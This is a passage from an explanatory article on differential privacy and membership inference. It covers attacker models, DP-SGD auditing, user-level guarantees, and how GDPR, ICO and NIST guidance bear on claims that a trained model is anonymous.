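With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with an FPR of 1% can reach a TPR of at most 2.7%. The same argument for the answer "non-member" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which is a tighter limit at higher false positive rates. Humphries and colleagues add the two inequalities to show that the membership advantage is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 for ε = 1. Earlier limits were looser. The limit from Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, is 1.72 here, which is above the largest possible advantage of 1. The limit from Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, is 0.63.

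The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At an FPR of 1%, the limit on the TPR is 55% for ε = 4 and more than 99.9% for ε = 8. Developers still use such values because smaller ones require more randomness, which reduces accuracy. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results on CIFAR-10 in which the best private classifiers labelled about 60% of images correctly at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to exceed 80%. Without differential privacy, the best classifiers exceed 99%.

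Small risks to individuals can also add up over a whole dataset. Gaucher and colleagues consider ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/(10*n*), with an attacker whose FPR is at most 1/(2*n*). The inequality then limits the TPR to about 0.65/*n*, so across all *n* members the attacker identifies at most about 0.65 members on average. Its chance of identifying at least one is therefore below two thirds.

### Why knowing the other records does not help

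In the experiment that Humphries and colleagues describe, the informed adversary must guess which of two candidate records, chosen by a coin flip, completed the training set. The two possible training sets are neighbours, so the differential privacy limit applies directly. The model is the only thing the attacker receives that depends on the coin flip, and only the randomness of training hides the answer. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that without this randomness, the attacker could train a model with each candidate added to the known records and see which one matched.

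The same limit applies to an attacker who does not know the other records, if the records are independent. This attacker's TPR and FPR are averages over the values those records might have. The rates satisfy the limit for each set of values, so their averages do too. Averaging this way requires that the target's presence reveal nothing about the rest of the training set.

Developers usually train private neural networks with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each record in a random batch, which describes how that record would change the model. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds normally distributed noise to the average. The usual privacy proof assumes that the attacker knows a great deal. In the version used by *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*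 (2026), the attacker receives the sum of all the other gradients at every step and subtracts it, leaving either the noise alone or the noise plus the target's gradient. Real attackers do not have this information, but the assumption simplifies the analysis.

It is sometimes realistic to assume that an attacker knows the training set. *Why Train More?* (Choi, Tople and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an auditor who checks whether a developer has deleted a record. The auditor may know both the dataset and the deleted record.

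### What the informed adversary achieves

The same inequality implies that if an attack has a known TPR and FPR, ε is at least ln((TPR − δ)/FPR). An auditor can run an attack many times to estimate these rates, then compare the lower bound with the ε the developer has proved. If the lower bound is higher, there must be a mistake in the proof or the code. If the two nearly agree, nobody can prove a much smaller ε for the same algorithm without assuming a weaker attacker.

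Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, ran such tests with increasingly powerful attackers. The weakest could only query the final model, and its target was an ordinary record drawn at random. On CIFAR-10, with a proved ε of 4, this attacker had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2%, a ratio that corresponds to an ε of about 2.1. But because 1,000 trials leave a lot of uncertainty about such low rates, they could certify an ε of only 0.31. Much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 is therefore due to the number of trials rather than the attacker's weakness.

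The strongest attacker chose the target's gradient directly, saw the model after every step, and designed the rest of the dataset. It gave every other image the label the untrained network predicted and set the learning rate to zero, so the other records would not interfere with the signal. The table shows the certified values for four of the attackers.

| Attacker | Data | Proved ε | Certified ε |
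|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record, final model only | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Designed record, all intermediate models | Purchase histories | 2 | 0.25 |
| New designed record at every step, all intermediate models | Purchase histories | 2 | 0.37 |
| Designed gradient and dataset, all intermediate models | Designed | 4 | 3.6 |

The last row shows that the analysis of DP-SGD is nearly exact for the attacker it assumes. The other rows leave open whether ordinary records are safer than the analysis guarantees or the attacks were poor. Letting the attacker see the intermediate models, rather than only the final one, made surprisingly little difference.

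An informed adversary can sometimes recover the missing record without having any candidates for it. For linear and logistic regression, Balle and colleagues give an exact formula that works whether or not the model overfits. For neural networks, their attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus one substitute image.
2. The attacker trains a second network to work out the substitute image from a shadow model's weights.
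3. The attacker applies this network to the target model's weights.

On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed images had a mean squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for the most similar image the attacker already had. The attack worked about as well when the substitutes came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, so the attacker did not need samples from the same distribution as the training data. However, the attack needed the network's starting weights. Without them, the error rose to 0.093, and on handwritten digits even five million shadow models did not help.

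### Audits with inserted and natural records

Auditors can now get close to the proved value without such extreme powers. According to Modi and colleagues, audits from 2024 and 2025 came within about 30% of it while observing only the final model. Some of these figures rely on statistical shortcuts, such as extrapolating from a fitted curve, and are not strict lower bounds.

The auditors still chose the target record. A typical audit inserts a canary, a single record made to stand out, such as a mislabelled image. The auditor checks whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, recommends canaries that give the attacker the best chance, so that the audit detects any leak that could occur in practice. For language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses pairs of tokens that never otherwise occur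 together. *Beyond Membership* (2025) designs the canary's gradient, putting all of it on the one weight that training changes least, where other records interfere little.

Such audits take a lot of computation, because the auditor may have to train well over 100 models with and without the canary. Inserting many canaries into a single training run takes less, but the canaries can then interfere with one another and weaken the audit. To limit this interference, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, design canaries whose embeddings are as close to perpendicular as possible.

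Canaries do not always reveal much more than natural records. In *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), an audit of synthetic data, adding canaries to one dataset raised the attack's score only from 0.533 to 0.549, where 0.5 is random guessing. The effect on another dataset was negligible. Even when a canary does leak, an auditor can't tell from it why a natural record leaks.

An outsider who can't insert records into the training data has to use ones already there. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses identifiers that occur there naturally. The auditor generates other identifiers of the same kind and checks how highly the model ranks the real one among them. If the identifiers are random strings, this works for the same reason that a publisher's secret versions of a passage do.

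In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) let the auditor use any known members and non-members, but correct for differences between the two groups. The auditor first estimates from each record's content alone how likely it is to be a member. Suppose this estimate is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. With ε = 1, seeing the model can multiply these odds by at most e ≈ 2.7, to about 11 to 1, so an attacker could be right about 92% of the time without violating the guarantee. An auditor who assumed even odds would expect at most 73% and wrongly report a violation. With the correction, Cebere and colleagues still obtained lower bounds on ε above zero for an image classifier and a small language model.

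A low audited ε is weaker evidence of privacy than a low proved one, as Modi and colleagues show with a modified DP-SGD. Their algorithm periodically scores every training record, for example by gradient length, and discards the highest-scoring ones. Inserted canaries are the kind of record it removes. The audited ε fell to nearly zero in many tests, while the proved ε did not change. The proof still holds because each score depends only on the record and the privately trained model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering.

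Modi and colleagues conclude that either their models are more private than the theory predicts or current audits miss some leakage. They found no other records nearly as exposed as canaries are under ordinary DP-SGD, which supports the first explanation. But a stronger attack could still raise the audited value, up to the proved ε.

### Guarantees for attackers who know less

A developer might be able to justify a larger ε if real attackers know less than the proof assumes. *Attaxonomy* (2024) argues that the attacker usually assumed is often far too strong to guide the choice of ε in practice. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much protection a given ε provides when the attacker is uncertain about the target's data.

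Suppose that the attacker would guess a secret correctly with probability *p* before seeing the model. When δ = 0, seeing the model multiplies the odds by at most e^ε, so the probability of success is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/*p*).

When a record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, *p* is one half, and ε = 1 limits the attacker's chance of success to 73%, the same as for the informed adversary. When the attacker has to guess a random nine-digit number, *p* is one in a billion, and even ε = 10 limits the chance of success to about 1 in 45,000. This helps explain why Balle and colleagues could stop their reconstruction attack with values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference.

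The result also covers attacks on many people at once. If an attacker without the model has a 1% chance of guessing a secret about each of 1,000 people, it would expect 10 correct guesses. With access to a model trained at ε = 1, it would expect at most about 27.

Swanberg and colleagues use their results to calculate which ε would protect different secrets a language model might reveal. They measure success as the increase in the attacker's probability of guessing correctly, divided by the largest possible increase, and keep this below 0.05 for the most exposed secret of each kind. A random nine-digit number needs an ε of at most 17.8, a name in an email 2.37, and a nine-digit password chosen by a person 0.25. The password needs much stronger protection because many people choose 123456789, which an attacker would guess anyway.

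These guarantees require that the targets' data be independent and that the developer know how well the attacker could guess without the model. A developer who mistook people's passwords for random numbers would choose 17.8 instead of 0.25. The attacker is weaker only in being uncertain about the targets. Swanberg and colleagues let it know all the other training records and even choose them.

Other researchers restrict the attacker differently. Humphries and colleagues mention an older framework, Pufferfish, in which the developer specifies the data distributions that an attacker might consider possible. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) considers an attacker who must estimate some of what the most powerful test assumes is known, and proves that noisy numerical answers have much stronger protection against this attacker. It recommends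 that developers report this result alongside the worst-case guarantee.

*Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) warns against replacing the worst case with an average one. An average-case guarantee effectively assumes a naive attacker who knows only the population's general characteristics, and it protects some people less than others.

Erlingsson and colleagues point out that most "relaxed" definitions of differential privacy only allow a more precise analysis of the same worst case and don't assume a weaker attacker. A better analysis can reduce the proved ε by orders of magnitude without changing how much the model leaks.

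The main objection to assuming a weaker attacker is that nobody can be sure what an attacker knows. *Differential Privacy* (2014), an economic analysis of how to choose ε, says a key benefit of the standard definition is that it makes no assumptions about what an attacker knows. Attackers also tend to gain data and computing power over time, as *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) notes, and a developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded. The same guide accepts that planning for the most likely outcome can be better than planning for the worst, unless the consequences would be immense. Swanberg and colleagues warn that developers could misuse the paper's results to justify weaker protection.

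### When training records depend on one another

The limit for attackers with less knowledge assumes that the target record reveals nothing about the other training records. Humphries and colleagues study a game in which this assumption is false. The owner picks one of several hospitals at random and trains a model only on its patients. Members are records from that hospital, and non-members are records from the others. Before seeing the model, the attacker cannot tell which hospital the owner chose and has no advantage. But once the attacker sees the model, all the training records provide evidence about the choice.

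In the extreme case, all the records at each hospital are identical. Choosing a different hospital then changes all *n* training records, and the factor in the inequality grows from e^ε to e^(*n*ε). This is consistent with differential privacy, which guarantees the e^ε bound only when one record changes.

Humphries and colleagues divided census records into two clusters of similar people, trained on one, and used the other as non-members. For ε of 1 or more, ordinary attacks came close to a perfect advantage of 1, although differential privacy limits the advantage to 0.46 at ε = 1 when records are independent. When they instead trained on patients from one Texas health region, the attacks improved only modestly.

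They also varied the share of men in the training set and removed sex from the records. Training only on women at ε = 0.01 gave the attacker about the same advantage as training on equal numbers of men and women without differential privacy. This comparison overstates the leakage, because part of the advantage comes from the difference between members and non-members that Cebere and colleagues correct for. The attacks labelled records with a low loss as members, and income was easier to predict for women even when the model had trained only on men. With mostly men in the training set, the attacker's advantage could even be negative.

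The attacks may also have recognised the group a record came from rather than the record itself. In the experiment with men and women, the models were about as accurate on new records with the same mix as on the training records, especially at low ε. An attacker with a fresh record from the training group would therefore probably have done about as well as one with a training record.

### Protecting all of a person's records

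A guarantee for single records also weakens when one person contributes many of them. Suppose Anna contributed 40 emails and the developer trained with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. Removing one email changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, so removing all 40 can change it by up to a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The guarantee for Anna is therefore ε = 20. The next table shows how quickly the limit on the TPR rises at an FPR of 1%.

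| Records from one person | ε for the person | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 40 | 20 | Almost 100% |

The guarantee still holds for each email. If Anna's other 39 emails are in the training set either way, an attacker with an FPR of 1% can detect the remaining one at most 1.6% of the time. But a weak adversary with fresh emails tries to find out whether any of her emails were in the training set, and the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that detects her almost every time, although such an attack may not exist. In the model of averages, 40 similar records can shift the published average 40 times as far as one record, while the noise that hides them stays the same.

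User-level differential privacy restores the limit by defining two datasets as neighbours if they differ in all the records of one person. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with an FPR of 1% can detect Anna's participation at most 2.7% of the time, however many emails she contributed. The limit holds for both the strong and the weak adversary if different people's data are independent. Auditors can test the user-level guarantee in the same way as a guarantee for single records. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) applies the same inequalities to datasets that differ in one user.

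To provide this guarantee, a developer can add up each person's gradients, limit the length of the total, and add noise in proportion to that limit. This requires much more noise than protecting single records. Suppose 256 people each contribute 40 numbers between 0 and 1, and the developer publishes the average. One number can change the average by at most 1/10,240, but one person can change it by up to 1/256, so the same ε requires 40 times as much noise. The developer would need 40 times as many people to reduce the noise to the level that protects a single number among the original 256 people.

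The developer could instead keep the guarantee for single records and reduce its ε from 0.5 to 0.0125, so that the total for 40 records is 0.5, but this requires the same 40-fold increase in noise. The developer could also use only one record from each person, which makes the two guarantees identical but discards 39 of every 40 records.

The developer also has to choose the unit that the guarantee protects, which Swanberg and colleagues note can be a record, a user or a household. If the unit is a customer's account, the guarantee covers every photograph in Anna's account but not the pictures of her in Bob's.

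## What a privacy assessment can conclude from each attacker

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide which attackers to test it against. Testing only the strong adversary seems efficient, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. The strong adversary can do whatever the weak one can.
2. The strong adversary's success rate is therefore an upper limit on the weak adversary's.
3. A model that resists the strong adversary is therefore safe from the weak one too.

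The argument works only if the strong adversary has all the weak adversary's information, uses the best possible attack and targets the same unit of privacy, such as one record or one person. A real test can violate any of these conditions.

### When the strong adversary lacks information

An attacker with both Anna's training photographs and last week's picture of her can ignore the training photographs, so the best attack with both kinds of data is at least as good as the best attack with fresh data alone. This argument doesn't apply to Abascal and colleagues' strong adversary, which receives training records instead of fresh samples and can't turn one kind into the other. On the celebrity photographs, it still had a higher TPR than the weak adversary at every FPR, but it also had twice as many photographs.

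Knowing the developer's methods can help an attacker more than having training records. On census data, the attacker in Suri and colleagues' study gained far more from copying the developer's procedure for balancing the sexes than from having some of the training records.

An assessor who wants one attacker to represent all the others has to give it everything they might have, including training records, at least as many fresh samples as an outsider could collect, reference data and the training procedure.

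### The attack tried and the best possible attack

Even when the strong adversary has all the weak one's data, only the best attacks are certain to follow the expected order:

- weak attack tried ≤ best weak attack ≤ best strong attack
- strong attack tried ≤ best strong attack

An assessor measures only the attacks tried, and the strong attack tried may do worse than the best weak one. For example, a strong adversary with a poor attack might identify 5% of participants, while a weak adversary with a better attack could identify 20%. Gaps this large are realistic, since LiRA found many times as many members on CIFAR-10 as an older attack given the same data.

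Haghifam and colleagues similarly point out in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that an algorithm's privacy in practice depends heavily on what the attacker knows, which is hard to reason about or measure. An auditor with too few reference records may miss a leak that a better-informed attacker could exploit.

If a weak adversary succeeds, anyone with the same fresh samples can repeat the attack, but when a strong adversary fails, the assessor learns only about that one attack. The number of trials limits even this conclusion, since an attack that finds none of 100 randomly chosen members could still have a TPR of 3%. A differential privacy proof avoids both problems because it limits how well any attack can do, including attacks the assessor didn't try.

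### One record, one person or one model

Testing single records can miss a risk to the person they came from. Suppose that using one of Anna's emails in training raises its score by 0.3 standard deviations. At an FPR of 1%, an attacker who tests one email detects it about 2% of the time, which looks harmless. If the attacker averages the scores of 40 such emails and the noise in each score is independent, the shift grows to 1.9 standard deviations and the TPR to 33%. A differential privacy guarantee for single records weakens in a similar way when one person contributes many of them.

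The argument does not apply to property inference. An attacker may be unable to tell whether any particular person's record was used to train a model, yet still be able to infer what share of the training records came from women.

Success rates also depend on what the tester keeps fixed between trials. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, distinguish four versions of the membership game:

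- **New model, new record:** The tester measures the average leakage of a training algorithm.
- **Same model, new record:** The tester measures the leakage of one particular model, such as one that a company is about to release.
- **Same record, new training sets:** The tester measures how much the algorithm reveals about that record, averaged over the other data.
- **Same record, same other records:** The tester measures leakage in one specific situation. If the tester chooses the worst possible record and dataset, this is close to what differential privacy limits.

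Ye and colleagues warn that attacks that look alike can measure different kinds of leakage. Suppose an attack on a released model identifies 50 of the 1,000 people in its training data. Each person might face a 5% risk every time the developer trains a model, or the same 50 unusual people might be exposed every time. The tester can tell these cases apart only by training more models with the same people in the data.

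### Four possible results

If both adversaries succeed, as they did with Stack Overflow topics (AUC above 0.9 for each), the model has retained something about the source as a whole. Anyone who can collect new posts on the topic can run the weak adversary's attack, so the developer can't prevent it by locking away or deleting the training posts. The result doesn't show that the developer trained the model on any particular post.

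On the celebrity photographs, only the strong adversary did well. Most of the measured risk came from people who could obtain copies of the training photographs, so deleting stored copies or restricting access to them would help. Someone without those copies might still succeed, because the weak adversary had only four photographs per attempt and a real attacker could collect many more.

Of the experiments, the handwriting one on FEMNIST comes closest to showing both adversaries fail. When each adversary labelled the higher-scoring half of the writers as participants, 61% of the strong adversary's labels were correct and 53% of the weak adversary's, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the strong adversary found few participants at a false positive rate of 1%. An assessor could report that these attacks, with 16 and 8 images, rarely identified anybody with confidence. To call the model safe,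 the assessor would need a proof, or at least tests with a much wider range of attacks.

None of Abascal and colleagues' experiments produced the remaining result, in which the weak adversary succeeds and the strong one fails, but it could happen in the model of averages. Suppose that photographs of one person vary much more (*v*² = 1) than people differ from one another (*s*² = 0.1). The owner averages 128 photographs from each of 256 people, and each photograph is a list of 1,024 numbers. At an FPR of 1%, a strong adversary with one training photograph detects a participant about 4% of the time, and a weak adversary with 100 fresh photographs does so about 31% of the time.

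The weak adversary can't outperform the strong one if the strong adversary also has the fresh photographs and uses the best attack. An assessor who sees the weak adversary do better should therefore check whether the two had equal batches, whether the strong adversary's attack was poor, and whether some of the "fresh" samples were copies of training records.

### Who holds which data

| Person | Data they are likely to have |
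|---|---|
| The person concerned | The originals of whatever they uploaded, and new records |
| A publisher or other rights-holder | The published works, though perhaps not the version the developer cleaned for training |
| An insider at the developer | Training records, and possibly the full list of members |
| A buyer of leaked data | A database that the developer may have used in part |
| A friend or former partner | Some of the same photographs or messages, and newer ones |
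| A stranger | Public posts or photographs |

A stranger is a weak adversary only if the developer trained on private data. If the developer trained on public web pages, a stranger who saves the same pages holds training records, perhaps without knowing it. Strong adversaries may therefore be the most common attackers of models trained on public text.

An attacker can also have training records without knowing that the model was trained on them. An insider with the list of members doesn't need an attack. But if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, and its database leaked without the diagnoses, someone who bought the database may need a membership inference attack to learn which patients have the disease.

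Anna can test whether a company used her album without violating her own privacy, and a publisher may want to prove that a developer used its articles. Both can use a successful attack to hold the developer to account. But a test that works for Anna also works for anyone else who has copies of her photographs, so a developer can't remove the privacy risk and keep this form of accountability.

### What regulators ask for

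The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people but not anonymous information, so developers have a reason to argue that a trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the law applied consistently across countries, explained how regulators should judge such claims in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

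The EDPB says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, so a low average attack success rate isn't enough if a few unusual people remain exposed.

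Regulators have to consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The relevant factors include the training data and method, how the developer releases the model, what additional information an attacker could obtain, and how much time and money that would take. Whether an attacker has training records or only fresh samples counts as additional information, although the EDPB's list of tests includes membership inference but not user inference. Limits on time and money would rule out few of the attacks on shared networks. Abascal and colleagues used no shadow models and spent about a tenth of a second per prediction on one graphics card, though an attacker would need access to the embeddings.

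The EDPB accepts that a regulator might require less resistance to attack from a model only employees can use than from one open to the public. It also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The same objection applies to treating a strong adversary's failure as proof of safety.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses a "motivated intruder" test, which it describes in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* The guidance concerns anonymised information in general rather than trained models. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the target. The ICO's examples include estranged partners, who may have copies of the same photographs the target uploaded, so the intruder may not be a weak adversary. Organisations must also consider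 hackers, rogue employees and intruders who would commit crimes to obtain valuable data, but they need not consider purely hypothetical risks.

The ICO does not treat an educated guess about someone's identity as a disclosure, even if the guess is right. By this standard, an AUC slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of disclosure, and even a low FPR may not be enough to show it. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%. If half of the people the attacker tests took part in training, about 95% of those it labels as participants really are. If only one in 1,000 took part, the figure is about 2%.

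The ICO placed this guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, so its details may change.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, for organisations that rely on a proof instead of attacks. The draft appeared in December 2023 and the final version in March 2025. NIST says the guidelines are meant to help organisations judge claims such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could re-identify a person in a database. A buyer needs to know ε, δ and the unit of privacy to translate such a promise into a limit on an attacker's TPR.

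### The EU's definition of personal data

The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the website Truth on the Market calls the proposed test "entity-relative", meaning that whether information counts as personal would depend on who holds it. A company that licensed a model but had none of the training records might have found it easier to argue that the model was anonymous in its hands, even if others could attack it successfully. Under the ICO's guidance, information can already be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

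In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (LexisNexis, *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*). The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data.

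The final text could still differ from the Council's, because negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet taken place. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament. Until a new law takes effect, developers have to work with the current definition.

### Worst-case or realistic attackers

The main reason to test the worst case, as with differential privacy, is that attackers gain data over time and a developer can't recall a published model. The ICO makes the same point about published data and wants organisations to reassess the risk when new attacks or datasets appear. Testing the strong adversary is also easier for the developer, who already has the training records. For a fair test with fresh samples, the developer has to set aside some of every person's records before training.

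Protecting against an unlikely attacker can make a model less useful. For example, in the model of averages, suppose there are 256 people with 8 records each, 256 numbers per record, *s*² = 0.1 and *v*² = 1, and each adversary holds 8 records. The owner wants to add enough noise to keep the TPR at 2% or less when the FPR is 1%. Enough noise to stop the weak adversary typically puts the average about 1.6 times as far from the true mean as before, compared with about 3.7 times for the strong adversary. If nobody outside the company could ever obtain the training records, most of the accuracy lost in stopping the strong adversary would bring no benefit.

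A realistic test can also help a developer choose a defence. Better security for stored training data would have addressed most of the leakage measured on the celebrity model, but almost none of the leakage measured on the Stack Overflow topics. A developer who tested only the strong adversary would have seen a high success rate in both cases and could not have told them apart.

For a model that anyone can download, a worst-case test is the better basis for a decision, because the developer can't correct a mistake later. The attacker in this test should have both training records and plenty of fresh samples. For an internal model with few users, assuming a realistic attacker is easier to justify, as long as the developer knows who has copies of the training data and repeats the assessment when that changes. The EDPB and the ICO both expect developers to consider unauthorised access, but neither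 requires them to plan for every conceivable attacker.

### What an assessor should report

The EDPB wants regulators to check whether a developer's documentation includes the threat model, the test results, and who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. A developer whose documents do not support a claim of anonymity may breach the GDPR's accountability rules. For inference attacks, the documentation has to state what data the attacker had, because the same model can look safe or exposed depending on which records the tester used.

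The table shows what an assessor would need to state, with the variance attack on celebrity photographs as an example.

| What to state | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|
| Data held about the target | Training photographs (strong) or held-out photographs (weak) |
| Number of samples per attempt | 8 (strong) or 4 (weak) |
| Unit of privacy | One person, with 22 photographs in training |
| Access to the model | Embeddings only |
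| Reference data | None for the score; true membership labels to find the threshold for a 1% FPR |
| What varied between trials | The choice of photographs, with the same model and people throughout |
| Participants and non-participants | 256 of each |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 61.2% (strong) or 2.9% (weak) |

The number of non-participants determines how low an FPR the assessor can measure. With 256 non-participants, a single false alarm puts the measured FPR above 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.1%, an assessor would need about 3,000 non-participants and no false alarms among them.
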